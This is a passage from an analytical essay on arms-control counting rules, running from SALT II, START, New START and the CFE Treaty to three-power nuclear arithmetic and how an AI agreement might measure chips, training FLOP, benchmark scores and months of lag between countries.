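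The treaty's strongest opponents thought the word "essential" hid a Soviet lead. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, argued this alongside the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for higher defence spending. They pointed to throw-weight, the heavy missiles and the uncounted Backfires, and argued that a president whose ICBMs were vulnerable might back down in a crisis. The figures above support their claims about land-based forces. Their argument about a crisis is weaker, because a Soviet leader who destroyed the Minuteman silos would still face several thousand warheads on submarines.

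Senators on the other side, among them George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire, complained that the treaty limited too little. In June 1979 the two countries had a combined 1,798 MIRVed missile launchers, and the treaty allowed 2,400, a third more. It also allowed each side one new type of light ICBM with up to ten warheads. Carter had approved such a missile, the MX, days before the signing.

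The administration answered both groups by comparing the treaty with having no treaty. It expected that without one the Soviet Union could have about 3,000 delivery vehicles by 1985, compared with the treaty's limit of 2,250. Its best argument was that the treaty limited the SS-18 to ten warheads, when the missile was large enough to carry 20 or more smaller ones. At 25 each, 300 SS-18s would carry 7,500 warheads instead of 3,000.

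This limit mattered for the plan to protect the MX by moving 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that an attacker would not know which ones to hit. Aiming one warhead at each shelter would use up three-quarters of the 6,120 that Soviet ICBMs could carry under the ceilings. Without the limit, the Soviet Union could add warheads more cheaply than the United States could build shelters. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General David Jones, called the treaty "a modest but useful step", which seems about right. But the case for it, like Kissinger's defence of the 1972 freeze, rested on a forecast of what the Soviet Union would otherwise have built.

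### Seven years without ratification

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. The Senate never voted on the treaty. Later that year Carter said that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement.

The promise had less effect than ratification would have had, because the deadlines for destroying weapons were tied to the treaty's entry into force. The Soviet Union therefore never came under a legal duty to scrap its 254 surplus delivery vehicles. For the overall totals, SALT II worked more like a freeze at the unequal levels of 1979 than like an equal ceiling. This was not true of the sub-ceilings on MIRVs, because both sides had begun below them and were building towards them.

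Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in May 1982 he said he would do nothing to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He accused Moscow of violations in 1984 and 1985 but still kept to the limits. In May 1986 he announced that the limits would no longer guide American decisions. That November the United States put one more B-52 with cruise missiles into service without retiring a MIRVed missile, exceeding the limit of 1,320.

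Reagan had offered a looser standard in his May statement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the United States would deploy no more delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, provided that the threat did not change significantly.

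## 1987–2026: warhead limits, bloc limits and a third nuclear power

A year after he exceeded the SALT II limits, Reagan signed a treaty with an equal ceiling of zero. Since the late 1970s the Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads that could hit Western Europe from Soviet territory. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the medium-range missiles the United States was about to send to Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Moscow refused, since it would have been trading existing missiles for planned ones. NATO began deploying the American missiles in late 1983. On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

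By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and the United States 846, so reaching an equal limit of zero required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many. A limit of zero also avoided the question of how many cruise missiles should count as equal to one SS-20. Gorbachev dropped the demand that the Soviet Union keep as many medium-range missiles as Britain and France had between them, because any such allowance would have made the limits unequal.

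A ban makes each hidden missile more valuable, as Brodie warned in 1946 about atomic bombs. The danger was smaller under the INF Treaty because both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads, but the Soviet Union still accepted American inspectors on its territory, including a resident team outside a missile factory at Votkinsk. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

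### Counting warheads instead of launchers

SALT II had counted launchers because satellites could see them. Once inspectors could visit missile bases, negotiators could also limit warheads. In July 1991, Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which allowed each side 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. It also required the Soviet Union to halve its force of 308 heavy missiles, which had alarmed SALT II's opponents.

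START I's limit of 6,000 warheads was partly an accounting figure, because the treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and counted bombers as carrying fewer than they could. The first 150 American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although they could carry 20, and the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each, although they could carry 16. These rules had almost the same effect for both countries. On these bombers, the United States could have up to 3,000 cruise missiles that counted as 1,500 warheads, and the Soviet Union up to 2,880 that counted as 1,440.

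| Agreement | Delivery vehicles, each side | Warheads, each side | How warheads count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | 2,250 | No overall limit | Not applicable |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 | 6,000 | Fixed number for each type of missile, with a discount for bombers |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | No limit | 1,700–2,200 | No agreed method |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed, 800 in all | 1,550 | Actual number on missiles, and one for each bomber |

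The last row comes from the *New START Treaty*. The limit of 700 covers missiles and bombers ready for use, and the limit of 800 also counts empty launchers and bombers out of service. Each party chose its own mix of missiles and bombers. Inspectors could visit a base to check how many warheads its missiles carried. Both countries met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018).

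The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* calculates that New START's warhead limit was 74% below START I's and about 30% below the Moscow Treaty's. These percentages compare totals that the parties counted by different methods. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* points out that a country already at 1,700 warheads would have had to remove only 150, and perhaps none because of the rule for counting bombers.

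A country with 1,490 warheads on missiles and 60 bombers that can carry 16 weapons each would declare 1,550 warheads but could deliver 2,450. The rule counted each bomber as one warhead because bombers normally stood without nuclear weapons aboard, so an actual count would have come to zero. Both countries had several dozen nuclear bombers, so the rule made the 1,550 limit less meaningful without giving either side much advantage.

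The two forces still differed within the same limits. Fred Iklé's 1974 phrase, "equal rights unequally exercised", describes this well. In September 2022, the last time both governments exchanged figures, Russia had 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers, and the United States had 1,420 on 659.

The American force had more room to grow quickly. A country with 400 missiles that each carry one warhead but could carry three can add 800 warheads from storage without building a missile. New START limited deployed warheads but not stored ones, so it did little to prevent this kind of breakout. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said the treaty ended because the United States wanted to use this capability, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

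### One ceiling for each alliance

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe changed the parties to the comparison. Sixteen NATO countries and six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited the weapons most useful for a surprise invasion, between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The American *Letter of Transmittal* gives the ceilings for each group of states:

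- 20,000 tanks
- 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles
- 20,000 pieces of artillery
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

A ceiling for each alliance made sense in 1990 because any war would have been between the alliances, and a small country did not need as many tanks as the Soviet Union. The members of each alliance divided its total among themselves. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not count them.

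The groups were already dissolving when the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty was signed. East Germany had joined West Germany, and therefore NATO, six weeks earlier. The Warsaw Pact disbanded in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December. The treaty came into force in November 1992, and within about three years the parties had destroyed some 50,000 weapons, according to the encyclopedia entry *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004.

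The tank allowances show how much this changed:

| Holders of the 1990 tank allowances | Tanks allowed | Position in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| The original NATO group | 20,000 | NATO |
| The Soviet Union's five allies | 6,850 | NATO |
| Russia | 6,400 | Russia |
| Other former Soviet republics | 6,750 | Outside NATO |

NATO members now held allowances for 26,850 tanks, more than four times Russia's. Legally, however, the groups had not changed. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* applies each ceiling to "the group of States Parties to which it belongs", so Polish tanks still counted together with Russian ones. The equal ceilings therefore no longer reflected the balance between any two sides that might fight.

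Russia had a reasonable complaint. The table overstates Russia's weakness, though, because NATO countries kept far fewer tanks than they were entitled to and Russia could station as many as it liked east of the Urals. In November 1999 the parties agreed to replace the bloc ceilings with limits for individual countries. NATO members refused to ratify the new version until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. The Arms Control Association reported Russia's objection that Slovenia and the Baltic states, which had never joined the treaty, had no limits.

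President Vladimir Putin decreed in July 2007 that Russia would suspend its participation in the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, and a law followed on 29 November, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *NATO countries suspend participation in Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty* (2023). The suspension took effect that December. Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023 and left on 7 November, according to *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

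A week before Russia left, Belarus suspended the treaty towards Poland and the Czech Republic, which formally belonged to the same group of states. After Russia left, NATO members also suspended the treaty. Germany wrote that its obligations had become largely one-sided without Russia.

### The end of the New START limits

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

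Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), while Moscow says it received no reply. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains that Washington did not want to cap its arsenal while China was expanding its own.

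Russia and the United States may have had an informal arrangement for a time. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, Kommersant was reporting that the two countries had no treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks. Both reports could be right, because a six-month deal made in February would have ended in August. The two countries no longer exchange figures, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether either has gone above 1,550.

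The three governments disagree about who should join the next agreement. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants China included. On 20 October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called for urgent talks and said that Russia could not ignore British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. China refuses to take part in reductions at this stage.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without numbers or a timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Trump told Reuters that a limit would be very hard to negotiate but that he would keep raising the issue.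 In December the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, wrote that no negotiations on limits were under way, and proposed that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces.

### Why two powers cannot both match the other two

Let a, b and c be the forces of three states. Suppose that A insists on matching B and C combined, and B insists on matching A and C combined:

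a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c

Adding the two conditions gives a + b ≥ a + b + 2c, which is possible only if c is zero. If C has any weapons, A or B must give up its demand. If C makes the same demand, all three demands can be met only if all three states disarm.

Having a fraction of the others' combined force is an easier condition to satisfy than matching it, but the fraction has a limit. If three states with forces a, b and c each want at least k times the combined force of the other two, adding the three conditions gives a + b + c ≥ 2k(a + b + c), so k cannot exceed one half. If all three build up to an equal ceiling, each has exactly half the combined force of the other two.

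Now let A and B stay at New START's 1,550 warheads while C grows:

| C's warheads | A's force as a share of B's and C's together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 600 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 61% |
| 1,550 | 50% |

The actual dispute is harder to resolve because Washington and Moscow add different countries to the other's side. Let u, r and c be the sizes of the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals, and f the combined size of the British and French arsenals. If the United States wants u ≥ r + c and Russia wants r ≥ u + f, both can be satisfied only if c + f = 0, which would require China, Britain and France to disarm completely.

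### The American case for counting two rivals

A treaty with Russia alone would hold the United States at a fixed number while China's total rose. Americans who want a larger force also worry that a war with Russia could leave the United States with too few weapons to deter China. In 2023, the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States warned of a world in which "two nations possess nuclear arsenals on par with our own" (quoted in Maurer and Maurer, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, 2023).

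How close China is to being "on par" with the United States depends on which warheads are counted. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026). That gives China 12% of the American total, but the total includes retired warheads. Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* cites an estimate of about 3,708 American warheads in 2023, which would put China at 17%.

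The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and on 20 November Trump said that China would catch up within ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. China had roughly 410 warheads in 2023 and has added about 70 a year since. At that rate it would have about 1,320 in early 2036, which is close to New START's limit on deployed warheads but only about a third of the American stockpile. Trump's forecast would therefore be right only if he meant deployed warheads or if China builds much faster.

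The best reply to the American case is the old standard of sufficiency. Suppose A thinks that 100 warheads landing on each of its two rivals would be enough. It needs 200 that survive an attack, and if those are on submarines at sea, it still needs only 200 when C doubles its force. Russia could also use the American reasoning to justify its own build-up, by adding British and French weapons to the American ones, and the American case includes no rebuttal to this.

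The reply fails if the United States also wants to destroy enemy missiles before they are launched. China began building about 300 new silos around 2021. Aiming two warheads at each would take 600, almost 40% of New START's limit of 1,550, and every further silo would add to the requirement. The disagreement over the limit is therefore mostly about what the weapons are for. A government that wants only to retaliate could accept a third power of China's size, while one that wants to target every silo would need either a larger force than New START allowed or a limit on China.

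### Why China refuses equal limits

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said on 16 October 2026 that China's forces were not remotely on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia. She said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks now, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026). China holds that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first.

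The 2026 estimates show what the usual rules would mean for each country:

| Rule | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | No change | No change | No change |
| Cut of 50% | Gives up 2,521 | Gives up 2,710 | Gives up 310 |
| Equal ceiling of 5,000 | Gives up 42 | Gives up 420 | May add 4,380 |
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | Gives up 4,042 | Gives up 4,420 | May add 380 |

A freeze would fix China at about an eighth of the American total, a much lower share than the one Japan rejected in the 1930s. A low equal ceiling would best fit China's stated principle, but the United States and Russia would have to scrap about four-fifths of their warheads. Trump told Reuters that it was hard for somebody to say "We have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we'll give up half."

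An equal ceiling on missiles and bombers might be easier. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. The paper suggests that China might promise voluntarily to observe that limit, though such a promise would be unstable without verification.

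China is probably reluctant in large part because of inspections. A state with a small force benefits more than a state with a large one when opponents don't know where its missiles are and how many are loaded, and New START's inspections would have removed much of that uncertainty. China's 2025 white paper on arms control instead calls for all five permanent members of the UN Security Council to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Critics call such a promise unenforceable.

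### Are the conditions of 1921 available again?

John D. Maurer and John H. Maurer compare this dispute with the Washington conference. They think agreement was possible there because voters and politicians in all three countries wanted to spend less, and because Britain and Japan feared American shipyards. Senator William Borah pressed Harding to call the conference, and the British economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921. Austen Chamberlain, Britain's finance minister, had little doubt that the United States would win a building race against Britain, and Admiral Kato Tomosaburo thought it would also beat Japan.

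They find neither condition in China or Russia today. China has no free press to question the cost of its build-up, and they expect it to refuse limits until its arsenal is close to the American one. They conclude that the United States should strengthen its nuclear and conventional forces, because rivals have made major concessions when they feared American power.

The INF Treaty supports them, since the Soviet Union accepted a limit of zero only after American missiles arrived in Europe, though a new Soviet leader also took office in between. SALT I fits their expectation about China, because the Soviet Union negotiated a freeze only when it had caught up in land-based missiles. The 1921 example supports their advice less well, since Harding's threat to outbuild everyone worked partly because nobody tested it. China might test such a threat now, since it is already building and has a far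 stronger economy than Japan had in 1921.

The Maurers leave out another condition that bears on the three-party problem, the end of the alliance that Britain and Japan had formed in 1902. Under the 5:5:3 ratio, the two allies' combined fleets would have exceeded the American fleet by eight to five. A separate treaty produced at the Washington conference ended the alliance, which made it easier for the United States to accept equality with Britain alone. American officials who add Russia's warheads to China's are assuming that the two might act together, and no limit on warheads would by itself remove that fear.

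## 2022–26: what could be counted for AI

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions gave outside researchers a reason to estimate how much computing power each country had, and four years later their estimates of the ratio between the two still differ by a factor of more than four. Nuclear negotiators could at least begin with launchers, which satellites could photograph. An AI agreement would have four main candidates for what to count: the chips a country holds, the arithmetic operations in one training run, the test scores of finished models, and the months by which one country trails another.

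### Training and running a model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, usually over weeks or months on thousands of chips, until the model does well on its training data. Using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. One answer takes little compute, but a company may serve millions of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that using more compute on each answer can make it better.

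Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Their usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The size of a run is then:

FLOP = chips × speed of each × share of that speed achieved × seconds

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, which came out a few months earlier. If the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s can complete a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days, and 10,000 can complete it in nearly four months. A limit on chips alone therefore does not limit the size of a training run, because a developer with fewer chips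 can run them for longer.

### Chips and processing power held

The simplest method is to count chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3:1. But the American chips are generally faster. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) weighted each country's stock by performance and put the ratio between 9:1 and 12:1.

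Much of the difference comes from the H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers after Washington tightened its export rules in 2023. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H100. CSIS expected China to have 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, two-fifths of its total for China, but together they would do the arithmetic of only about 285,000 H100s. Counting all accelerators equally ignores how much slower these chips are, just as counting all warships equally ignores the difference between a cruiser and a battleship.

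Most researchers therefore convert every chip into "H100-equivalents" by its speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The estimates still disagree:

| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of accelerators, projected for the end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3:1 |
| Epoch AI | Performance of chip clusters in each country, May 2025 | About 75% of the world | 15% | 5:1 |
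| Epoch AI | Compute that has gone to each country since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7:1 |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | Chips weighted by performance, April 2026 | – | – | 9:1 to 12:1 |
| Epoch AI | Compute owned by companies, end of 2025 | Over 70%, in five companies | Just over 5% | About 14:1 |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's dataset of computing clusters, the third from customs records and Chinese production figures in its *Geopolitics of AI*, and the last from its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

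One organisation can publish both 5:1 and 14:1 because the figures measure different things. The ownership figure counts chips sold to companies based in China as Chinese. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where those chips are, and it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the rented chips at about a million H100-equivalents, more than its estimate for any other single source of China's compute.

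Counting smuggled and rented chips as China's changes the ratio a great deal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. Including them raises China's share from 5% to about 8% and cuts the ratio from 14:1 to about 9:1. The rented chips are roughly another 5% of the stock. If they all belong to the American companies in the table, counting them as China's instead makes the shares 65% and 13%, a ratio of 5:1. Negotiators would have to decide which country's total includes a chip that is in Malaysia, belongs to an American company and is rented by a Chinese one.

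The same problem exists inside the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A limit on the chips each developer owns would hardly affect either of them.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* converts Epoch's ownership data to gigawatts and puts China's share at about 11% instead of 5%, presumably because Chinese chips use more power for the same amount of computation.

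Even a perfect count of H100-equivalents would misstate what the chips can do. Epoch AI says the conversion is most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed. Running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, so ChinaTalk thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users, though it counts as about a seventh of one. Two countries could therefore have a 10:1 ratio for training and a much lower one for running models, as the navies of 1927 could have equal tonnage and unequal guns. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for running models that includes memory and the links between chips.

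### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is hard to hide completely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a site in Inner Mongolia using satellite images, company disclosures and a model that estimates electrical power from cooling equipment. In June 2025 the analysts judged one building operational, based on coloured smears in an image that showed the cooling tower fans were turning. In March 2026 they did not yet count a second building as operational, because a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was visible above its towers. They counted it in May, partly because cars were parked outside. By August 2026 they estimated the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

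The last step, estimating chips from power, is the weakest. The analysts cannot see the chips, so they infer the type from what Huawei had available. They also assume that racks are about 76% full, a figure reported for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000.

CSIS expects China to conceal some of its capacity. It suggests that China could place a cluster among aluminium smelters or near a large hydroelectric dam, where its power use would look like ordinary industrial demand. It also suggests that the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance only one or two years later. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data on computing clusters as lower bounds for similar reasons.

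China publishes totals, but they are hard to compare with foreign ones. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788 exaflops (788 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) for June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, which equals about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a claim of 1,590 exaflops for the end of the year, made in a government speech. If that figure is also 16-bit, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China.

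The choice of numerical precision can change the measured gap between two countries' computing capacity. CSIS compared a Chinese target of 300 exaflops with 2.21 million H100s in American laboratories, which it counted at 4 petaflops each, and found the American figure about 30 times larger. But an H100 reaches 4 petaflops only in 8-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips zeros. If the Chinese target is in 16-bit operations, like the 2025 total, each H100 should count as about 1 petaflop, which makes the American figure about seven times larger.

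### Total compute or concentrated compute

CSIS argues that even a correct national total would be the wrong measure, because China needs enough compute in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. It compares this to nuclear deterrence, which does not require parity. A cluster of 100,000 chips, roughly the number used in the largest American training runs when CSIS wrote, would take about 2% of China's 4.6 million accelerators, and a cluster of 500,000 would take 11%.

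The American total also includes a lot of compute that does not go into frontier models. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories use much less than the whole stock, although their share is rising quickly. A country that concentrated its chips on one project could offset part of a 10:1 disadvantage.

But a laboratory needs much more compute than its final training run uses. Epoch AI reports that most compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments, so a developer with only enough chips for the final run could do little of the research needed to do it well. It would also need chips to run the model afterwards. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

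The largest clusters have also grown. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. CSIS itself expected that by 2030 a single frontier model could need millions of chips, at which point national totals would matter again. The concentration argument is therefore strongest for the next few years. A treaty based on this argument would limit the size of the largest cluster each country may build. It would also have to deal with reports, mentioned by CSIS, that Chinese developers already train models across several data centres.

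### FLOP in one training run

A limit on training FLOP applies to the model instead of the country's stock of chips, and 10²⁵ operations count the same on any hardware. The developer could work out the number fairly exactly from its own records. Outsiders mostly have to guess, as with Epoch's figure for o1.

Training compute is also only one part of what makes a model good. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, and applied it to a smaller model. A developer near a cap could do the same, or let the finished model use more compute on each answer. It could also divide the work among several runs and use the output of one to train the next. An agreement would need counting rules for each of these methods,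 and the rules would have to anticipate methods not yet invented.

### How better software erodes a cap

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP set in 2026 would permit, in 2028, a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2026 methods. To keep the permitted ability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level every year.

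Nobody knows the right rate well enough to write it into a treaty. Several older estimates cluster around three or four. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Newer estimates run much higher, as this table shows:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What a fixed cap is worth after two years |
|---|---|---|
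| Lowest in a survey by Epoch AI | 1.1 | 1.2 times as much |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 4 to 36 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, the standard figure | 3 | 9 |
| Best guess of Epoch's Anson Ho | 10 (range 2 to 50) | 100 (4 to 2,500) |
| MIRI, models of 2023–25 | 16 to 60 | 256 to 3,600 |
| Highest in Epoch's survey | 300 | 90,000 |

The survey and Ho's guess are in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The fifth row comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of ability, it tracked the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far and measured how fast the requirement fell. It includes post-training, which the 2024 paper mostly left out. MIRI's figure is probably more relevant to a cap, since the parties would want to know how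 soon a capped developer could reach a level that others had already reached. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead measured how much more capable models became at a fixed compute budget. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

The highest rates are hard to believe over long periods. Ho points out that tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two models' algorithms do not look that different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and some from methods that work better with more compute.

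*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained small models with old and new methods. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounted for 72% of the gains the paper measured. If the second explanation is right, and progress mostly comes from applying a few such methods at ever larger scale, a cap on scale also slows the progress that would otherwise erode the cap.

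Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* roughly estimates that with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every eight. The compute allowed under a cap would then go about 3.6 times as far after two years, rather than eight times. Almost all of the slower gain came from the switch to the Transformer, which has already happened. But these experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, millions of times below a current frontier run, so the result may not hold at the scale a treaty would limit. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

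AI itself could speed up the erosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a world in which chips and human researchers stay fixed while AI systems do more of the research that improves AI. Progress kept accelerating on its own in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency gains affected the outcome more than all the other inputs combined. The model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, so it leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments or training would stop the process. Still, a freeze on chips would not necessarily stop AI from becoming more capable.

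### Tested capability

Counting what models can do would avoid the erosion problem, because test scores already include the gains from software. Capabilities are also closest to what governments worry about, since a country does not fear another's FLOP as such.

Anyone with access to a model can test it, so outsiders know a good deal about released models but almost nothing about unreleased ones. SALT II could count missiles by how they had been tested because both governments could watch the flights, whereas a developer can evaluate a model unobserved inside its own data centre.

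Scores are also easy to distort. Developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks so that it looks more capable than it is, and a ceiling would give them an incentive to release a model that does worse on the test than it could. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the parties would have to keep agreeing on new ones.

No single score settles which country is ahead. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra led in mathematics, with 170, while Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164. The index also has no natural zero, so ratios between scores are meaningless and Astra cannot be called 1% better than Fable.

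One kind of AI work can be measured on a scale with a real zero. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person takes. According to Tadepalli, this length has doubled every four to seven months. If one country's best model could do five-hour tasks and another's only three-hour tasks, the ratio would be 5:3, as in the Washington treaty. At that rate of doubling, the second country would reach the first's present level in about three to five months.

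### Months of lag

That calculation turns a ratio into a delay, and the same method works for compute. Effective compute is the FLOP a developer has multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Suppose A has ten times as much of it as B, and that it grows 15-fold a year for both. B reaches A's present level when its own has grown tenfold, which takes t years, where 15ᵗ = 10. In general:

lag in years = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth)

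Here the lag is ln 10 / ln 15, or 0.85 years (about ten months). The 15 is the fivefold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs (the trend in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) multiplied by a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. The next table shows the lag in months for other assumptions.

| Ratio of compute | Growth of 5× a year (no software gains) | Growth of 15× | Growth of 50× (tenfold software gains) |
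|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 10:1 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 14:1 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 30:1 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

At 15-fold annual growth, the disagreement over whether the chip ratio is 3:1 or 14:1 amounts to about seven months.

The formula is only an illustration, because it depends on several assumptions that are probably false: growth is constant and equal in both countries, the ratio of national totals also holds between the best laboratory on each side, B has the same software as A on any given date, and ability depends only on effective compute. If B's software were a third as efficient as A's, a 10:1 compute ratio would become an effective ratio of 30:1, and the lag would be 15 months.

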